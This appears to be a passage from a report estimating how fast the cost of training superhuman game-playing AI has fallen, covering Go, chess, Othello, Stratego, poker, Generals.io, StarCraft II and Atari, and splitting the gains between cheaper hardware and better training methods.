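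The last row comes from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023). Volunteers have continued KataGo's training since November 2020, and nobody has fully recorded their hardware, so Wang and colleagues scaled up the third run's total in proportion to the training data. They treat the result as a minimum because the later games used larger networks and deeper searches. The latest network on KataGo's training site was trained on about 6.5 billion rows of data, compared with 2.9 billion in 2022. The same calculation puts its training at about 36,000 GPU-days, or $1.3 million.

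The price also fell very unevenly. It dropped by a factor of about 50 between ELF OpenGo and KataGo's second run, then by only about 30% over the next six months. ELF OpenGo was a faithful copy of an expensive method, and nobody had yet tried hard to make it cheap. A forecaster who extended the first drop would have expected superhuman Go to cost a few hundred dollars by 2020.

The record of complete reruns stops there because the volunteers started from the third run's networks. In August 2026, KataGo's developers switched to transformers, the type of network behind language models. They describe the new models as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier ones. But the first of these models came out before the project used transformers for self-play, so they learned from games that older networks had already generated, and we can infer little from their success about the price of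 training from scratch.

Newer chips have lowered that price. An H100 has about eight times the peak speed of a V100 and rents for around $2 an hour. If each H100 replaced five to eight V100s, repeating the first two weeks of KataGo's third run would cost between $2,200 and $3,500.

### Were the programs equally strong?

A claim that the price fell by a factor of 50 depends on the two programs being equally strong. The evidence for this is good for KataGo and ELF OpenGo, because they played each other directly. KataGo also won when both programs had nine seconds per move instead of the same number of search steps, taking 246 of 400 games.

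The comparison with Leela Zero is weaker. Wu gave both programs 1,600 search steps per move, but Leela Zero's final networks had twice as many layers, so each step took about twice as much arithmetic. This favours Leela Zero, so KataGo's advantage is probably greater than the estimated tenfold.

DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so no one outside the company can test any of these programs against it. Tian and colleagues call their network "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's network of the same size, and no one can claim much more than that. The price drop from AlphaGo Zero to KataGo therefore rests on a much looser comparison than the drop from ELF OpenGo to KataGo.

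Ratings cannot fully replace direct games. Tian and colleagues explain that a program's rating rises whenever it beats the version just before it, even if it has become worse against older versions. KataGo's developers reduce this problem by using a varied pool of opponents, but warn that ratings may still not carry over to other programs, especially when the gap is large.

Whether a program is superhuman also depends on how long it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues linked the programs to human ratings by assuming that ELF OpenGo's prototype, at the 80,000 search steps per move it used against professionals, was at least 400 points above the world's top player. By their figures, KataGo's 19-day network rates at least 4,395 with 80,000 steps and about 3,560 with 1,600, compared with 3,845 for the top player. The programs' ratings are minimum estimates, since a program that wins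 every game could be stronger than the result shows. On the same figures, the 19-day network would need about 6,000 steps to match the top player, which takes a few seconds on one V100. The weaker 7.5-day network would need about ten seconds. Both are therefore probably superhuman at normal playing speeds, but neither has played a professional under match conditions.

A match in July 2026 gave a rare measurement of the gap between people and the best program. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favor. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* values that handicap at about 18 points. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. In 2018, Shin was one of the four professionals who played ELF OpenGo's prototype without a handicap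 and lost every game.

The best human players have also improved. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, thinks even three stones would have been difficult if players hadn't spent ten years learning from AI. A program that was barely superhuman in 2019 might not beat the best player of 2026, so a milestone's price can rise slightly even if training doesn't change.

A program with a very high rating can still lose to a weaker player. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to exploit KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against a version playing at superhuman strength. The opponent won by causing KataGo to make a rare blunder, but it lost to human amateurs. Training it took about 2,200 GPU-days, or $80,000. Human experts then learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs. Whether KataGo counts as "better than the best humans" therefore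 depends partly on whether its opponents may study it first.

### MLPerf, a benchmark with a fixed target

A public benchmark in which everyone trained to the same strength would avoid many of these problems. MLPerf Training, run by the industry group MLCommons, came close to this. It measures how long a computer system takes to train a model to a set quality, and for several years one of its tasks was to train the Go program Minigo. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results*, Minigo had to win half of its games against a fixed earlier version.

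In July 2019, NVIDIA completed this training in under 14 minutes. In June 2021, its Selene supercomputer took just under 16 minutes, as HPCwire's *Latest MLPerf Results* (2021) reports. The later run took longer because the task was harder. The organisers had moved it to a full-sized board and raised the strength a program had to reach, as Silverton Consulting's *ai ml dl hardware performance results from mlperf* (2020) explains.

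The benchmark also measured time instead of money, and a faster run can cost more. AIwire's *Nvidia, Google Tie in Second MLPerf Training ‘At-Scale’ Round* (2019) reports that Intel's training runs took 14.43 minutes on 32 machines and 77.95 minutes on one machine with a different processor. The faster run used about six times as much machine time. The benchmark's main division also required everyone to use the same model and training method, so its results could not have shown savings like KataGo's. MLCommons last offered the task in version 2.1.

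### Chess

A cost-based milestone for chess is only interesting if it requires the program to learn by self-play, because chess programs were superhuman long before they could teach themselves the game. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and Stockfish's developers say that version 18 is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware.

The starting point is AlphaZero, whose chess training run cost between $33,000 and $132,000 up to the moment it passed Stockfish. It later won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. Stockfish was already far above any human at the time, so reaching superhuman chess must have cost less. Stockfish has also become harder to pass. Version 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18, so a milestone that names Stockfish as the opponent should also name the version.

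Leela Chess Zero, the chess counterpart of Leela Zero, is the best-known open replication. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as a reimplementation of AlphaZero whose network comes from a community effort. As with Leela Zero, volunteers donated the computing, so there is no bill, and estimating the cost in dollars would require a record of which computers they used and for how long.

The most ambitious recent proposal for cheaper training is *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025), which modifies Leela Chess Zero's search. The search normally assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. Search-contempt instead examines the opponent's replies for only a few steps, then freezes their probabilities and samples from them. The program therefore looks for positions that an opponent would misjudge at first glance. Joshi expects these positions to be better training material because the network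 itself evaluates them badly.

Joshi measured playing strength with an existing network. In a 100-game match against the ordinary search, search-contempt won 37 games, drew 46 and lost 17, with both sides set up to produce equally varied training games. This is a lead of 70 Elo points, but with only 100 games the true lead could be anywhere from about 20 to 125. Search-contempt did much better when the program started without its queen, winning 58% of these games against a fixed opponent at 800 search steps, compared with 35% for the ordinary search.

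The saving in training cost is only a projection. Joshi suggests that a few hundred thousand games, costing tens of thousands of dollars, might be enough to train a top program from scratch, but did not train one. The main evidence is that training on about 200,000 games had a large effect on networks meant to play with a missing piece. But those networks started from fully trained Leela Chess Zero networks, so the cost of the 200,000 games excludes the earlier training that gave them most of their chess knowledge.

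The size of the forecast saving also depends on the starting price. Joshi assumes that AlphaZero cost tens of millions of dollars to train. At rental prices, its full nine-hour chess run would have cost between $74,000 and $296,000. If the rental estimate is right, a cost of tens of thousands of dollars would be a modest improvement, especially for eight years of progress.

### Othello on free computers

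A strong self-taught program can cost little to train for Othello, a simpler board game in which players flip each other's discs. Norelli and Panconesi trained OLIVAW entirely on Colaboratory, Google's free cloud service. Nineteen people lent their accounts to generate games, and the program played about 50,000 in 30 days. To get more out of each game, OLIVAW also learned from positions it had searched thoroughly but never played.

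Norelli and Panconesi paid nothing for computing, but we can estimate what it would have cost. Each game took between 6 and 30 seconds, so all the games took between 80 and 420 GPU-hours. The GPUs were older and slower than V100s. Even at $1 an hour for them and $6.50 an hour for the TPUs that updated the network, the whole run would have cost well under $1,000.

OLIVAW beat the Italian champion 4–0 but lost 2–1 to a former world champion, and Norelli and Panconesi do not claim that it is superhuman. In a tournament between several versions of OLIVAW and of Edax, a leading Othello program, the strongest OLIVAW finished first, although it narrowly lost its series against the strongest Edax. In that series, Edax searched millions of positions per move, compared with OLIVAW's 10,000.

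*AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning* (Scheiermann and Konen, 2022) reduced the cost of training further by using search only during play. Its agent learned Othello in under two hours on an ordinary processor and beat Edax up to level 7 (the level sets how many moves ahead Edax looks). OLIVAW's strongest version, using the same number of search steps, beat Edax at level 8 by 7–3.

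## How far has the price fallen in hidden-information and real-time games?

In Go and chess, both players see the whole board. In a hidden-information game such as poker, each player knows something the other does not, and a player who always acts the same way in the same situation gives that knowledge away. Good play therefore has to be partly random, and self-play can easily cycle through the same strategies without improving, as in rock-paper-scissors. Real-time games such as StarCraft often hide information too, and they take a lot of computation to simulate.

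### Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type stays hidden from the opponent until it fights. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned the game purely by self-play. In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the online platform Gravon and took third place in both the yearly and all-time rankings. Its training used 1,024 TPU nodes and about 5.5 billion games.

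Three years later, six researchers at American universities did much better for much less. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, report that their program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, one loss and four draws. The main training run used 16 H100s for a week. A second network, which guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, took four H100s another four days:

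16 × 168 hours + 4 × 96 hours = 3,072 GPU-hours

This costs about $6,100 at $2 an hour, or between $4,600 and $9,200 at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Sokota and colleagues estimate the cost at under $8,000. By their count, the main run's compute cost was about 1/500 of DeepNash's, and it played about 1/30 as many games (163 million) and used about 1/100 as many training examples.

DeepNash's price is much less certain than Ataraxos's. Sokota and colleagues estimate $3.0–4.5 million at 2025 prices, based on one developer's recollection that training took two to three months on third-generation TPUs. Their estimate implies about $2 per node-hour, a quarter of the $8 that Agarwal and colleagues used for a four-chip board. If a DeepNash "node" was a whole board, like a "TPU" in the AlphaStar paper, the run cost $12–18 million and the ratio of Ataraxos's price to DeepNash's is closer to 1/2,000.

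Ataraxos is also stronger than DeepNash. Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had left Gravon by 2022, and that DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program. They have an interest in rating their rival low, but results from demonstration games at the Stratego World Championships support them. DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9 in 2023, and Niemeijer was among the players who beat it. Ataraxos won 38 and lost 2 in 2025. The price of training a program as strong as DeepNash has therefore probably fallen by more than a factor of 500. A direct match could have shown how early in its training Ataraxos passed DeepNash, but DeepMind told the team that DeepNash's code no longer works.

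Superhuman Stratego has no earlier price to compare against, because Ataraxos was the first program to reach that level. That first success cost less than $10,000, so a forecaster who expected it to be expensive, with prices falling over the following years, would have been wrong.

### What made Ataraxos cheap

Much of the saving came from a fast simulator. Sokota and colleagues wrote a version of Stratego that runs on the same GPUs as the network, with each GPU playing 1,536 games at once. They designed it to make roughly 10 million board updates per second. At that speed, simulating the 208 billion moves of the main run would take less than six of its 2,688 GPU-hours. Simulating the game took about 30% of the spending on OpenAI Five.

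The other main technique keeps self-play from cycling through the same strategies. Training penalises Ataraxos for departing from a fixed, nearly random way of playing, in which it picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for that piece. This is a form of regularisation, the use of penalties to keep a network from extreme solutions. In rock-paper-scissors, the penalty would pull the program back towards an even mix whenever it began to favour one option.

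A strong penalty makes large updates safe, but it also leaves the program playing too randomly. Sokota and colleagues therefore began with a strong penalty and large updates, and reduced both together. In training round t, the weight of the penalty on moves was

weight = 0.05 ÷ t^0.3

The run lasted about 42,000 rounds, so the weight fell from 0.05 to about 0.002. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, fell from 0.0001 to 0.000005. When the team weakened the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then became too predictable to learn much more. DeepNash also used regularisation, but its penalty had a constant strength and pulled the program towards its own earlier strategies. Each time training settled, the result became the reference point for the next stage.

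Ataraxos also updated its network using only those of its own moves that turned out much better or much worse than expected, at most a quarter of the total. This made each training round about 2.5 times faster, and the program learned more from each game.

Some of Ataraxos's strength comes from test-time compute, which the training price leaves out. Before each move, it guesses the hidden pieces, plays out 1,000 continuations and adjusts its choice. This takes about 1.26 seconds per move on an H100 and adds about 120 Elo points. DeepNash did not search. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the search costs less than a tenth of a cent per move, so it hardly changes the comparison.

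The same methods worked cheaply in three other games. One was Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. After about 1,200 H100-hours of training, which cost about $2,400, the program won all four of its 50-game series against top players. Another was *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game for three, in which a program trained for 224 H100-hours (about $450) beat the best earlier programs. Sokota and colleagues do not report *dou dizhu* matches against people.

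The cheapest result was in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. One L40, a cheaper data-centre GPU, trained the playing network in two days and the guessing network in one, which would cost about $70 at an assumed $1 an hour. The two-player version scored perfectly in 77.5% of its games, and Sokota and colleagues say that it needed about a hundredth of the compute used for the previous best result.

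### Poker

In poker, the large fall came much earlier. *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Its self-play training took 12,400 core-hours, or eight days on a 64-core server, and needed no GPUs. Brown and Sandholm estimated the cost at about $144 at discounted cloud rates. Libratus, their two-player program from 2017, used roughly a thousand times as many core-hours, about 12 million, not counting experiments and evaluation. Some of those went to searching during its match, so training alone fell by a smaller factor, though still in the hundreds.

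Most of the saving came from a better way to search during play. Libratus worked out the later parts of a hand all the way to the end. Pluribus looked only a few moves ahead and assumed that each player would then continue with one of four prepared strategies. Because this search corrected the strategy from training, that strategy could be much cruder.

Libratus and Pluribus played different games, so the comparison is not strictly between programs of equal strength. Six-player poker is harder to analyse, but Pluribus never had to beat the two-player specialists whom Libratus faced. A two-player program from 2018 by Brown, Sandholm and Amos used the same kind of search and beat two earlier leading programs with only a four-core processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. It did not play a match against professionals.

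The methods that made poker AI cheap could not do the same for Stratego, because they keep track of every hand an opponent might hold. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands, while Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements of pieces. Sokota and colleagues made search work in Stratego by using a network to sample likely arrangements.

### Generals.io

Generals.io is a browser game in which players spread armies across a grid and try to capture the opposing general. They see only the cells next to their own territory and can move every half second. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) spent seven days training an agent on four H200s, a newer version of the H100. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the 672 GPU-hours cost about $2,000. The agent runs on a laptop without a GPU.

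The agent finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the public ladder. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18. The second result is much less conclusive, since the agent's true win rate against that player could be as low as 51%. The game has only several thousand active players, so its best players have faced less competition than the best Go or StarCraft players. Other developers have built on the published code. The agent had dropped to second place by the time Straka (2026) wrote *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, an account of the project.

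Straka's previous agent had reached only the top 25, with a more complicated training method. That agent first imitated 16,320 human games, then trained against a small pool of its own past versions, with extra reward for gaining land, armies and castles. The new agent starts from random play, always plays against its current self, and receives a reward based only on whether it wins or loses.

Straka attributes the old complications to a shortage of games. The original simulator ran at most 8,800 turns per second on a 64-thread machine, while the new one runs on a GPU and reaches 42.8 million. The number of training rounds implies that the final agent played about 40 billion turns, which would have taken more than seven weeks on the old simulator, even without the time needed to run the network. The new training method still includes one human-designed aid, which is to start the two generals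 close together, so that random play sometimes produces a win, and move them apart in five stages as the agent improves.

Straka and colleagues also tested several parts of the recipe separately:

- **Averaging the network.** The deployed network is a running average of its versions over roughly the last thousand rounds. From round 4,000 on, it was 65 Elo points stronger than the latest version on average, and it was still 32 points ahead at the end. The averaging costs almost nothing.
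- **Skipping unsurprising moves.** Agents that trained on only part of their moves, as Ataraxos did, were 150 to 250 points stronger after a day on one GPU. They learned about as much per turn as the others but completed more rounds.
- **Extra rewards.** Rewards for land and armies gave a lead of 150 points after one day on one GPU, which shrank to 90 after two.

The result for extra rewards matters for milestones with very low budgets. The simple recipe is good enough at $2,000, but someone with $100 would probably do better with the extra rewards. Straka reports an earlier test in which the extra rewards slowed learning from the start, but the paper's test deserves more weight because it used four runs of each kind.

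The paper also reports compute used beyond the final training run, which few papers do. The listed experiments used about 3,550 GPU-hours, more than five times as many as the final agent. That ratio is above the 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues estimate for language models, even though it leaves out earlier development runs.

### StarCraft II

Two Chinese teams built cheaper successors to AlphaStar in 2020. Like AlphaStar, both programs learned first from recorded human games, but they covered only a small part of the game. AlphaStar had 12 agents, four for each StarCraft race, so a fair comparison with a single-race program uses a third of AlphaStar's $4.3 million replication cost, or about $1.4 million.

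TStarBot-X, which Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) built at Tencent, has the better hardware record. It trained for 33 days, or 792 hours, on 288 V100s and 12,600 processor cores. At the prices used for the earlier systems, the cost is

288 GPUs × 792 hours × $1.50 ≈ $342,000

12,600 cores × 792 hours × $0.02 ≈ $200,000

or about $540,000 in total. DeepMind's two-cent rate was for interruptible machines, however, and Tencent used standard ones. At five cents per core-hour, the total is about $840,000.

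For 40–60% of AlphaStar's price for one race, Tencent got a weaker player. TStarBot-X learned only Zerg against Zerg, on one map, and did not have to move a camera to see its units. It started from 309,571 human games and used some hand-written rules. It beat one player from the Diamond league 5–0 and two from the Master league 5–0 and 4–1, but neither Master player specialised in Zerg. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, one league above Master.

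Han and colleagues first tried and failed to copy AlphaStar's league on their smaller budget. With less computing, the agents trained to exploit weaknesses in the main agents would have needed more than ten days for each training period, and shorter periods left them too weak to be useful opponents. The team had to start these agents from models that already specialised in particular human strategies. Scaling down AlphaStar's method is apparently not enough to make it cheap.

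*SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) reports that StarCraft Commander, or SCC, beat two professional champions 2–0 in best-of-three matches in June 2020. SCC used 105,034 human games, about a ninth as many as AlphaStar, and the longest training run for any agent lasted 58 days. Each agent collected experience from 1,000 copies of the game, compared with 16,000 for AlphaStar.

SCC's developers say it needed an order of magnitude less computation than AlphaStar, which suggests a price of around $400,000. But SCC trained only for Terran against Terran on one map, while AlphaStar learned all three races. Compared with a third of AlphaStar's cost, the saving is closer to a factor of three or four. SCC's four games against two professionals, who had to play under the same restrictions, are also weak evidence of professional strength, especially as a Grandmaster had won two games out of five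 against an earlier version.

None of these prices include the human games, because Blizzard, the game's publisher, provides them for free. SCC's developers found that a network that had imitated only 4,638 games did about as well against the game's built-in opponent as one that had imitated all 105,034. The larger collection helped only when the team also trained on more examples at a time.

Researchers with smaller budgets often use microRTS, a much simplified strategy game. *Gym-µRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that trained for about 60 hours on a machine with one GPU and beat the leading programs from past competitions on one small map. Training it would cost less than $100. But its opponents were other programs, so we can infer little about the price of beating skilled people.

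### Atari: fewer frames can mean more computing

A method that learns from less experience is not necessarily cheaper. Much of the research on Atari games, for example, aims to reduce the number of frames a program needs for training. DeepMind's Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames to pass the human baseline on all 57 games of a standard set. *Human-Level Atari 200x Faster* (Kapturowski et al., 2022) reduced this 200-fold.

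The computing bill depends on how much work a program does with each frame. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, reached roughly human scores across 26 games with 400,000 frames of each, about two hours of play. DeepMind's 2015 version of DQN used 200 million. Both programs make one decision every four frames, but DQN updates its network once every four decisions, and the newer program updates it eight times per decision:

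DQN: 200 million ÷ 4 ÷ 4 = 12.5 million updates

Newer program: 400,000 ÷ 4 × 8 = 800,000 updates

The newer program trains on 500 times fewer frames than DQN but makes only 16 times fewer updates, and its network is much larger. A rough count of the network's connections suggests that each update takes about 80 times as much arithmetic, so the whole run takes around five times as much as DQN's. The newer program also scores higher, so some of the extra computing improved its play.

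Skipping unsurprising moves made the Generals.io agent much cheaper to train, even though it did not reduce the number of turns the agent needed. Whether sample efficiency saves money depends mainly on how much it costs to generate experience. An Atari frame or a turn of Generals.io costs almost nothing to produce, so extra network updates can easily cost more than they save. StarCraft games are expensive to run, so a method that needed a tenth as many would cut the processor bill by about 90%.

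### Why prices fell so unevenly

| Game | Earlier system | Later system | Change in price | Are they equally strong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | DeepNash, $3.0–4.5 million or more | Ataraxos, about $6,100 | At least 500 times lower | No, the later one is stronger |
| Poker | Libratus, about 12 million core-hours | Pluribus, 12,400 core-hours | Hundreds of times lower | Unclear, as the games differ |
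| Hanabi, two players | Previous best program | Ataraxos, about $70 | About 100 times less compute | No, the later one scores higher |
| Generals.io | No superhuman system | Straka and colleagues' agent, about $2,000 | No earlier price | Not applicable |
| StarCraft II, one race | AlphaStar, about $1.4 million | SCC, about $400,000 | 3 to 4 times lower | Unclear, as SCC was tested on one map |
| StarCraft II, one race | AlphaStar, about $1.4 million | TStarBot-X, $540,000–840,000 | About 2 times lower | No, the later one is weaker |

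Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the small fall in StarCraft. In 2020, both teams worked hard to reduce AlphaStar's computing needs, and Tencent could afford 288 GPUs for a month. They still saved much less than the teams in poker and Stratego.

That explanation fits Stratego better, though only partly. DeepMind's DeepNash was the best Stratego program for three years, until a small university team surpassed it for the price of a used car. But the team also relied on ideas that did not exist when DeepNash was trained. Sokota and several others on the team published the theory behind its regularisation in 2023 and its search method in 2024.

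SCC and TStarBot-X came before both, so they are weak evidence about what StarCraft would cost with current methods. Straka and colleagues' result is encouraging because their agent needed neither a league nor human games to learn Generals.io, a real-time game with hidden information. But that game is far simpler than StarCraft, so the same method may not work for StarCraft.

Current methods also don't reduce the cost of running StarCraft itself. Excluding GPUs, TStarBot-X's processors cost about $200,000, 20 times the budget in Parallel's sample question. Stratego and Generals.io became cheap partly because their rules are short enough to rewrite for a GPU. Straka and colleagues checked their version by replaying 10,000 recorded games, and every board matched. StarCraft has far more rules and its code is not public, so a faithful copy would take a great deal of programming. That work would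 not count towards the cost of the final training run, so an agent could meet a $10,000 cap even if its team had spent many times that amount on the simulator.

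## How much of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and how much from better methods?

KataGo and ELF OpenGo trained on the same type of chip, so better methods account for all of the roughly fiftyfold difference in their training costs. Most comparisons are harder to interpret because the later team also had newer chips. Ataraxos, for example, trained on H100s, while DeepNash used TPUs from several years earlier.

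Savings from hardware and methods multiply, so the easiest way to compare them is to count halvings. A cost that falls 32-fold has halved five times. If computing became four times cheaper over the same period, hardware accounts for two of those halvings and methods for the other three:

hardware's share = log(hardware factor) ÷ log(total factor) = log 4 ÷ log 32 = 40%

### How much computing a dollar buys

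Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), writing for Epoch AI, collected the prices and peak speeds of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. For the 26 of these GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspect that this faster rate partly reflects laboratories choosing better GPUs over time, so they recommend a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

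Epoch AI's latest estimate is faster, at about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). Epoch measures performance per dollar by dividing the combined peak speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

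The gap between the two estimates is weak evidence that progress has sped up, because they measure different things. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured speed in 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves out much of what newer chips do best. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman attributes additional gains to number formats designed for machine learning and to tensor cores, circuits specialised for multiplying matrices.

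These trends depend heavily on numerical precision. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second if each number has half as many bits. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu cite a study by Bergal (2019), in which price-performance doubled every 4.4 years in 32-bit arithmetic, every 3.0 years in 16-bit, and every 1.8 years in a 16-bit mode that combines multiplication and addition. They distrust the last figure because it rests on only nine data points. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speed to keep old and new chips comparable.

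The most optimistic trend is "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, under which GPUs improve 25-fold every five years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that this figure compares 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Gains from using fewer bits also cannot continue for long, because going from 32 bits to 4 takes only three halvings and leaves little room for more. Epoch AI's latest estimate accounts for the difference in bits by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits.

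Lower precision saves money if the network can tolerate it. Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos with a 16-bit format and found that each training round took substantially longer without it. But the saving can be much smaller than the chip's specifications suggest. Braun's chess program, for example, ran only about 30% faster after moving from 16 bits to 8.

### Renting became more expensive in 2026

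These trends are based on purchase prices, while replication cost depends on rental prices. In 2025, Sokota and colleagues put the cost of renting Ataraxos's 3,072 GPU-hours at less than $8,000, or at most $2.60 an hour. Rental prices then rose sharply. Between January and October 2026, they rose by 35% for the H100, 160% for the newer H200, and 120% for the B200, a Blackwell chip, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive to rent.

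The current price also depends on where one looks. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of actual transactions with a median advertised price of $3.53. The cloud company Nebius charges more than either. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives its on-demand rate for an H100 as $4.50 from 1 October, up from $3.85. This was Nebius's second increase in three months, according to Gopal and Jayaprakash, in *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. For Ataraxos, the differences are large enough to matter:

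| H100 price per hour | Where the price comes from | Cost of Ataraxos's training |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | Epoch AI's general rate | $6,100 |
| $2.74 | Transactions, October 2026 | $8,400 |
| $3.53 | Median advertised price, October 2026 | $10,800 |
| $4.50 | Nebius, on demand, October 2026 | $13,800 |

The same training run can therefore fall under or over a $10,000 cap with no change in method. Ordinary processors, which run the StarCraft game itself, have also become more expensive. Nebius raised its price for some of them by 25%.

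Newer chips give renters only a little more computing per dollar. Nebius charges $8.50 an hour for a B200, 1.9 times its price for an H100. A B200's peak speed is a little over twice an H100's, so renters get about 20% more computing per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that buyers get about 75% more from Blackwell chips like the B200 than from an H100.

Purchase prices have also risen since Epoch AI's series ended. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and $16,000 in 2026. It attributes the increase to strong demand and a shortage of memory chips that the research firm TrendForce expects to last through 2027. Hardware can therefore add to the cost of a milestone over a year or two, although one expensive year does not overturn the trend toward cheaper hardware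 since 2006.

### Hernandez and Brown's measure of better methods

To isolate the effect of better methods, Hernandez and Brown counted operations instead of dollars. They defined algorithmic progress as a reduction over time in the compute needed to reach a past level of performance. Their main target was AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, where its top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of images. They trained newer networks from scratch, mostly with publicly available code, and recorded how much compute each needed to match that accuracy.

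The total is the number of passes through the training images, times the number of images, times the operations per image. Every network trained on the same 1.28 million images, so the number of images cancels out. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion:

(90 × 0.77) ÷ (4 × 0.39) ≈ 44

The compute needed fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown compare this with an 11-fold improvement in hardware under Moore's law, the long-running trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Better methods account for about 60% of the combined gain, counted in halvings.

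A network can take less computation to train even if it needs more arithmetic per example. GoogLeNet, from 2014, used 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet but made only 8 passes through the training data, so its total number of operations was 4.3 times lower.

The 44-fold figure depends on some fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the improvement would have been 30-fold and the halving time about two months longer. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the learning rate fell during training, because many of the newer networks reached the target just as the rate dropped abruptly. This change alone often raised the networks' measured efficiency two to four times. However, the figure excludes savings from lower precision and better utilisation, which also reduce the cost of training.

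The results for games are much less reliable. For Go, Hernandez and Brown started from OpenAI's estimate that AlphaZero used 4.4 times less compute in total than AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so they calculated

4.4 × 700,000 ÷ 390,000 ≈ 8

and, taking the two systems to be about a year apart, a halving time of four months.

The apparent saving in compute from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero may not exist. Silver and colleagues compared AlphaZero with the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, but OpenAI's compute total for AlphaGo Zero, 1,860 petaflop/s-days, fits the 40-day run much better. By Huang's estimates, the three-day run used about a twelfth as much, or roughly 155 petaflop/s-days, while AlphaZero needed about 230 to match it. The comparison is also weak because DeepMind announced the two systems only two months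 apart.

For Dota 2, Hernandez and Brown compared OpenAI Five with Rerun, which needed a fifth of the compute two months later. That implies that the compute needed halved every 25 days, but this rate is unlikely to continue, since Rerun had the final design from the start. OpenAI Five also had to adapt as the game's publisher adjusted the balance between characters about every two weeks. Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota results come from single research groups over short periods, so these rates are not comparable with the one for image recognition.

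### Old and new chess programs

Chess programs provide a longer record, but most of it concerns test-time compute, because until recently they searched using hand-written rules for judging positions and needed little training. The record is still relevant to training costs because a self-play system like KataGo spends most of its training compute on search.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs about one handicap stone a year over three decades. Grace estimated how much strength a program gains when its computer's speed doubles, multiplied this by the number of doublings, and attributed the rest of the improvement to software. By this estimate, hardware accounted for about half of the progress in both games. The chess estimates are very noisy, and any error in hardware's share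 causes an equal and opposite error in software's.

A more direct approach is to run a new program at the speed of an old computer. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) did this with Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs that search without a neural network. Hippke limited how many positions the program could search, then simulated 10,000 matches against slower versions of it and against older programs. Stockfish 8 played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom Deep Blue beat in 1997, on a computer that could execute 68 million instructions per second. An ordinary desktop processor from 1994 could execute about 70 million. Deep Blue ran on a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips.

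Hippke concludes that better software reduced the computing needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, equal to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. But Hippke's test did not use a real 1994 computer. It kept the memory constant, which may favor the new program, and the dates assigned to each speed could be off by up to two years.

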